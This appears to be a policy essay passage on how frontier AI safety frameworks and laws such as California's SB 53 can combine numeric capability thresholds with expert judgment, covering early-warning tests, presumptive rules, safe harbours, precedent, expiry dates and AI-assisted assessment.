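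Precise thresholds and outside assessors may work well together. In the experiments with financial officers, strong oversight reduced aggressive reporting under the precise standard, where the temptation was otherwise greater. An assessor can also check fairly easily whether staff followed a published test procedure. Judging whether they interpreted ambiguous evidence reasonably takes more expertise, and the developer can more easily dismiss the assessor's conclusion as a difference of opinion.

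### Holding developers to what they publish

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance.

The penalty is small compared with the cost of serious safeguards. Calfee and Craswell show that the right fixed fine equals the harm that a little more care would prevent, divided by the resulting fall in the chance of punishment. In the earlier example, a safeguard prevented $5 million of harm. If the safeguard reduces the chance of a fine by 5 percentage points, the fine should be $100 million. If the reduction is only 1 point, the fine should be $500 million. A $1 million fine with a 5-point reduction would justify spending only $50,000 on the safeguard. Bad publicity from a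 court case might influence a developer much more than the fine.

Such a law can also discourage developers from making precise promises. Under SB 53, a lapse like Anthropic's three-day delay in testing could count as a violation, which a vaguer promise would avoid. Two developers may test equally often, but the one with the more specific promise takes the greater legal risk. Developers can also keep their legally enforceable commitments separate from their other statements. GovAI mentions that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

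In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project read the company's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against a model acting on its own goals, and alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it did not believe this model could do.

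Both sides accepted the High rating, so a more exact capability threshold would not have prevented the dispute. The text was ambiguous about what the rating required. OpenAI both wrote and interpreted that text, which put it in a stronger position than a company facing a vague law written by someone else.

Companies often dislike vague standards that an outsider will interpret. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify such standards and will even accept less favourable rules if they are clear. A developer may therefore write more precisely if it expects a regulator or court to interpret its words. This gives lawmakers a reason to provide for outside interpretation as well as penalties.

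Courts could help by interpreting unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with insurance policies. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to state the autonomy condition in its framework before releasing the model. But a developer could respond by promising less, and a court cannot enforce a safeguard that the framework never mentions.

The law can limit this by requiring a minimum level of detail, as the European Union's Code of Practice does when it asks signatories for measurable risk tiers. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021) describes a similar tradeoff in accounting, where standards based on judgment give investors more relevant information but are harder to enforce. A regulator that insists on detail will find violations more easily, but developers may supply figures that barely reflect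 the risk unless someone else checks them.

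## Ways of combining numbers and judgment

A framework or law can fix a number for one part of a decision and leave the rest to judgment. Five such combinations are common.

| Form | What is fixed | What someone judges | Main saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning number | A score that triggers a full assessment | Whether a model above the score is dangerous | Adjudication cost for models below the score |
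| Presumptive rule | A figure above which safeguards apply unless there is good reason to depart from them | Whether the reason is good enough | Adjudication cost in ordinary cases |
| Safe harbour | Measures that are always enough | Whether a different approach is as good | Prediction cost for those who use the fixed measures |
| Precedent | The result and reasons of an earlier determination | Whether a new model is similar enough | Adjudication cost for later models |
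| Expiry date | A number and the date it lapses | What should replace it | Errors from an out-of-date number |

### Early-warning numbers

Google DeepMind introduced early-warning evaluations in May 2024 and promised to run them often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical capability level. The company's current framework defines an alert threshold for each critical level. If a model reaches the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, consult experts as needed and draw up a response plan.

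An early-warning number is cheaper to specify than a number that settles the whole question, because it only has to be low enough. Suppose it costs $2 million to specify instead of $6 million, the test costs $0.2 million per model, and a full determination still costs $1 million. If 30 percent of models trigger the warning and need a full determination, the average cost per release falls from $1 million to $0.5 million, and the developer recovers the $2 million after four releases.

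The saving disappears if more than 80 percent of models set off the alarm. At 90 percent, the average cost is $1.1 million, so judging every model from the start would be cheaper. Anthropic's quick biology tests may have reached that point by February 2026, when its models passed most of them.

A developer far behind the frontier has the opposite problem, since hardly any of its models come near a dangerous level. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such companies, starts with cheap preliminary tests and a threshold for general capability. The company can put off the expensive tests for specific dangers until its models are capable enough to warrant them.

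Google DeepMind's alert thresholds leave room for judgment. The framework gives no figures for them, and the company may base them partly on expert opinion. If a model reaches an alert threshold but staff conclude that it is still far from the critical level, they may change the threshold. This is reasonable after a false alarm, but a company could keep raising the threshold whenever a model reached it. Outsiders could check for this if the company published each change and the reasons for it.

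The response can also be too flexible. Under the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, if a model triggered an early warning before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take additional steps such as running more precise early-warning tests. Given that choice, a company in a hurry would presumably run more tests rather than pause.

### Presumptive rules

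Under a presumptive rule, a model that crosses the threshold gets the safeguards unless someone shows good reason to exempt it. The European Union uses training compute in roughly this way. A presumptive rule differs from an early-warning number mainly when the full assessment is inconclusive. The safeguards then stay in place under a presumptive rule, whereas evaluators using only an early-warning number might not require them.

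In the earlier example of 20 models, 4 of them dangerous, the test with the low cut-off flagged 8 harmless models and missed 0.2 dangerous ones on average. Evaluators could then judge only the flagged models, at $1 million each. Ordinary evaluators would clear seven of the eight harmless models but also wrongly clear one in eight of the dangerous ones. Evaluators who follow a presumption would be as cautious as the careful judges in that example. They would keep safeguards on 2.5 harmless models on average and wrongly clear only one dangerous model in 40.

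| Method | Total cost if a false alarm costs $5 million ($ million) | Total cost if a false alarm costs $20 million ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off alone | 80 | 200 |
| Ordinary judgment of every model | 126 | 156 |
| Cautious judgment of every model | 61 | 136 |
| Low cut-off, then ordinary judgment | 152 | 167 |
| Low cut-off, then cautious judgment (presumptive rule) | 83 | 121 |

These totals leave out specification cost and assume that the test and the evaluators make their mistakes independently. Adding ordinary judgment to the alarm is worse than using ordinary judgment alone, because a dangerous model gets through if either the test or the evaluators miss it. The presumptive rule is the cheapest method when false alarms are expensive, since it removes most of them and adds few misses. When safeguards are cheap, the presumptive rule costs slightly more than applying them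 to every flagged model.

A presumptive rule saves little adjudication if everyone contests it, as Diver warned about pilots petitioning against the age limit. A developer that could avoid $5 million of safeguards would pay $1 million to contest the rule whenever it had more than a one-in-five chance of success. In the example, even cautious evaluators clear almost half of the flagged models, so every developer would contest the rule. The rule could require stronger evidence, which would discourage weak cases but leave safeguards on more harmless models.

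The presumption also depends on the developer having to convince someone else. If the same officers argue for an exception and decide whether to grant it, the burden of proof may have little effect.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a way of complying with the law that is sufficient but not required. European law often uses technical standards this way. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Principles to Rules* that a company that follows a technical standard written by an officially appointed body benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with the law. A company that uses another method has to show that it complies.

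A safe harbour can cost developers less than a compulsory list. Suppose a set of security controls costs most developers $10 million but would cost one developer, which has an unusual network, $30 million. That developer could get equal protection from its own design for $15 million. If the list is only a safe harbour, the developer can spend another $2 million showing that its design is adequate and still save $13 million. The others can follow the list without having to predict anyone's judgment.

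Google DeepMind's security requirements have a similar structure. The company recommends a security level for each critical capability level. For models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends Security Level 2+, which takes the second level of a scheme by the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures may include background checks and round-the-clock incident response. A model that reaches the recommended level counts as adequately secured, but the company may also decide that a different level is adequate.

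One ground for such a decision is that the security matches or exceeds what others apply to models with similar capabilities. If every developer used this ground, a single careless competitor could lower the requirement for all of them. The recommended level also requires judgment, because Google DeepMind adopted RAND's security goals without its list of concrete measures, and someone must decide whether a set of controls meets those goals.

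If a safe harbour's requirements are too weak, they can become the usual level of protection. Developers that would have done more may stop once they qualify, like Korobkin's considerate neighbour, who plays music just below the noise limit.

What qualifies a developer for the safe harbour also matters. A developer can get a low score on a capability test by testing its model poorly, so a safe harbour for low scores rewards poor testing. A safe harbour for specific safeguards at least requires the developer to build them. Low scores are therefore a better basis for a safe harbour when an outsider runs the test, or when the model is so weak that the quality of the test hardly matters.

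### Precedent among determinations

Google DeepMind already uses a limited form of precedent. It conducts a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs much better, and the change could undermine the company's earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Staff can often decide this using general benchmarks and a short version of the early-warning tests.

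Comparing a new version with the last one that had a full assessment prevents many small improvements from escaping notice. If five updates each made a model 8 percent better by some measure, none would look important compared with the version just before it, but together they would make the model 47 percent better.

This saves money only if the earlier reasons are on record. A bare announcement that a model was "below the threshold" does not show which evidence was decisive or how close the decision was, so evaluators of the next model have to start again. The developer's own staff may be able to use an internal file, but other developers and outside assessors need a published one.

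OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 separates the tests used to assess each level of biological capability from "additional informational assessments", so a later reader can at least see which results were meant to count toward the assessment.

OpenAI's biology tests also show how a precedent can lose its value. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary from September 2026, considered it clear that Astra had reached High biological capability but not Critical, partly because its scores were not much better than those of the earlier model Sol. But OpenAI was replacing two of its tests for the Critical level. The company cannot compare scores on a new test with earlier determinations unless it runs both the old and new tests on at least one model.

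Officers must also follow precedent even when they dislike the result. Suppose writing up a determination in enough detail for others to use costs an extra $0.3 million, and doing so cuts the cost of a similar case from $1 million to $0.2 million. The first later case then more than repays the expense. But if officers follow precedent only when it suits them, staff have to prepare a full $1 million case every time, and the extra $0.3 million is wasted.

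*Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) examines cases in which the US Supreme Court forbids lower courts to turn one of its standards into more specific rules. Coenen found this useful in some circumstances but thought the Court should do it sparingly, because it keeps lower courts from helping to develop the law and the Supreme Court then learns less about how to refine its own standard. A company that insisted on a fresh overall judgment of every AI model could have the same problem. Its evaluators see most of the cases, and their working rules might be the best source for a future threshold.

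Precedent can also preserve mistakes. If a company wrongly decides that a certain amount of help with a weapon is not "significant", it may repeat the error with each new model. It therefore needs a way to overrule earlier decisions, preferably with a public explanation so that outsiders can tell whether it is correcting a mistake or changing its mind for convenience.

### Expiry dates and scheduled revision

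An expiry date forces a developer to confirm or replace a number before it becomes useless. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

A year may be too long to use a single test without review. On the S-shaped curve used earlier for FrontierMath, the best score passed 80 percent about nine months after launch, so a yearly review would have come three months late. A developer testing eight releases a year would have used a nearly worthless test on two of them in those three months. A better trigger for retiring the test would be, for example, two models in a row scoring above 80 percent.

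The developer may not have to replace the whole test. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method to estimate how hard each benchmark task is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Many tasks no longer gave useful information, but others still distinguished between models. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks.

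Dropping the uninformative tasks changes what a score means, so the cut-off has to change too. A model that solves all 60 easy tasks and 10 of the 40 hard ones scores 70 percent on the full set, but only 25 percent on the hard tasks.

The rule that applies after a numerical threshold expires is as important as the expiry date. A developer that dislikes the safeguards has a reason to delay a replacement threshold if the safeguards lapse with the old one, but a reason to hurry if every new model needs full safeguards until a new threshold is set. A developer might also hold back a release until a strict threshold expires. The framework can prevent this by applying the old threshold to any model whose training began before the expiry date.

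Scheduling threshold revisions in advance makes it harder to choose a new number to suit a particular model, though it does not make the number more accurate. A change made on a date fixed a year earlier is less suspicious than one made the week before a launch.

### Starting with principles and moving towards rules

The five forms leave open how much detail to fix at the start and who should add the rest. Schuett and colleagues propose a way to decide this for laws on frontier AI. They place each requirement on a spectrum from high-level principles, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, to specific rules, such as one prescribing a particular testing procedure. A law can contain requirements at many points on the spectrum, and the right point for each may change over time.

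Their principles are close to Kaplow's standards, but the company interprets a principle first and the regulator then reviews what it has done.

Four questions set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be:

- How well do experts understand the risks?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce them?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How well do the companies' incentives match the law's purpose?

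Four more questions help decide whether legislators, regulators or the bodies that write voluntary technical standards should add the detail: what expertise and information each body has, how often the requirement needs updating and how hard it is to update, what incentives each body has, and whether those above it can supervise it.

Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023.

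| Practice | How specific the requirement should be | Who should add the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them | Abstract for now | Developers, with regulators overseeing their policies |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Abstract for now | Mainly developers, who know best how to draw out a model's abilities |
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Regulators, with advice from companies and civil society |
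| Security, including protection of model weights | In between | Regulators and technical standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
| Letting outsiders report flaws | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulators for software flaws; standards bodies and companies for the rest |
| Marking AI-generated material | Rather specific where existing technical standards can be adapted | Technical standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
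| Research on AI risks | Fairly abstract, with more detail on access for outside researchers | Government institutes for broad priorities; researchers for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Technical standards bodies for goals; developers for methods |
| Checking training data | Quite abstract for now | Mainly developers, since standards bodies may lack expertise and access to the data |

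They call the framework a coarse tool and are unsure exactly where many requirements fall. Still, the broad pattern is plausible. Governments know what information they want about a model, but not which test score shows that it is dangerous.

Schuett and colleagues advise lawmakers to start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The law should gradually become more specific as good practices emerge. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can assess those practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. If this is wrong, they accept that relying more on rules may be better.

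They are less certain what to conclude from developers' conflict of interest. It could favour rules, because companies may interpret a principle to suit themselves, or principles, because companies may game a rule. Close oversight is meant to deal with both problems.

### Anthropic's path from numbers to judgment

Anthropic reversed this sequence, starting with numbers in 2023 and moving to judgment in 2024. Its experience mostly supports the advice to start with principles, because it had fixed its numbers before it understood the risks well.

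Similarly, American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules for power plants. The rules seemed too burdensome, yet they failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island, and from the 1990s the regulators moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues point out that these regulators at first knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators do not have that advantage, so early rules for AI may fare worse.

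Anthropic's experience provides less evidence about the later move to rules, since evaluators still have to judge each model against the company's more detailed 2026 thresholds. That move would require tests to mature faster than new models make them obsolete, which has not yet happened for automated research.

Anthropic also dropped its prespecified tests two years before it gave METR's staff employee-like access. Schuett and colleagues wanted close supervision from the start and suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

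Numbers can still be useful at an early stage. Anthropic's numbers, for example, helped expose its lapses. A developer could get this benefit by publishing provisional numbers that expire early and using them to trigger an assessment.

### Software that turns broad aims into specific instructions

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that technology will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a broad aim, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, for every situation. A driver might see a speed limit calculated for that car, road and weather. An AI developer might enter a model's test results and planned users and receive a list of the safeguards the model needs.

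Cheap software could also have the opposite effect. According to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, better legal search and prediction make standards more attractive because people can more easily find out how a court will apply them.

The cost model allows for both possibilities. In the original example, a numeric threshold breaks even after 10 releases if developers always learn in advance how it will apply. If software makes a judged criterion as cheap to predict as a number, the break-even point rises to 15 releases. If the software also cuts the cost of each judged determination from $1 million to $0.3 million, the break-even point rises to 120. If it also cuts the cost of writing the number from $6 million to $1 million, the break-even point falls to 20.

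These savings are worth having only if the software's judgments are good. Software that sets speed limits can be trained on records of millions of journeys and many accidents. No such record exists for AI-assisted pandemics, so software that assesses whether a model gives "significant help" with a weapon would have to be trained mostly on expert opinion.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models predict such opinions. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

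Human researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and almost all the models scored too close to 50 percent to reliably distinguish from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at other kinds of work.

The test is small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each model, so it is weak evidence about which model is best. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. In a comment on *TASTE*, a reader objected that people had only about ten minutes for each proposal, while Fable used little reasoning and could not search the web. Both might do better with more time. Still, the test used pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences, and a developer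 needs judgment most when the evidence is less clear.

Asking a model many times may not help much, because copies of one model are likely to share many of the same mistakes. Eleven judges who are each right 60 percent of the time would reach the right answer by majority vote about 75 percent of the time, but that assumes their mistakes are independent.

Models do much better when an experiment can show whether they are right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. The benchmark measured how much compute a model needed to match the best human expert's score on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much.

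TASTE and TasteVal test research, so neither directly measures how well a model would decide whether another model had crossed a threshold. Their results suggest software can already help design and run capability tests, but give much less reason to let it decide what an ambiguous result means. A developer that uses its own model as the judge also still has a conflict of interest, because its staff choose the model, write the instructions and decide which evidence to provide.

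The human part of the TASTE experiment may be more useful for determinations at present. Researchers agreed 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion, when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments made with strong confidence. Evaluators could likewise judge a model separately, then discuss their disagreements and record why they changed their minds. Agreement would not prove them right, but the record would make their decision easier to use as a precedent.
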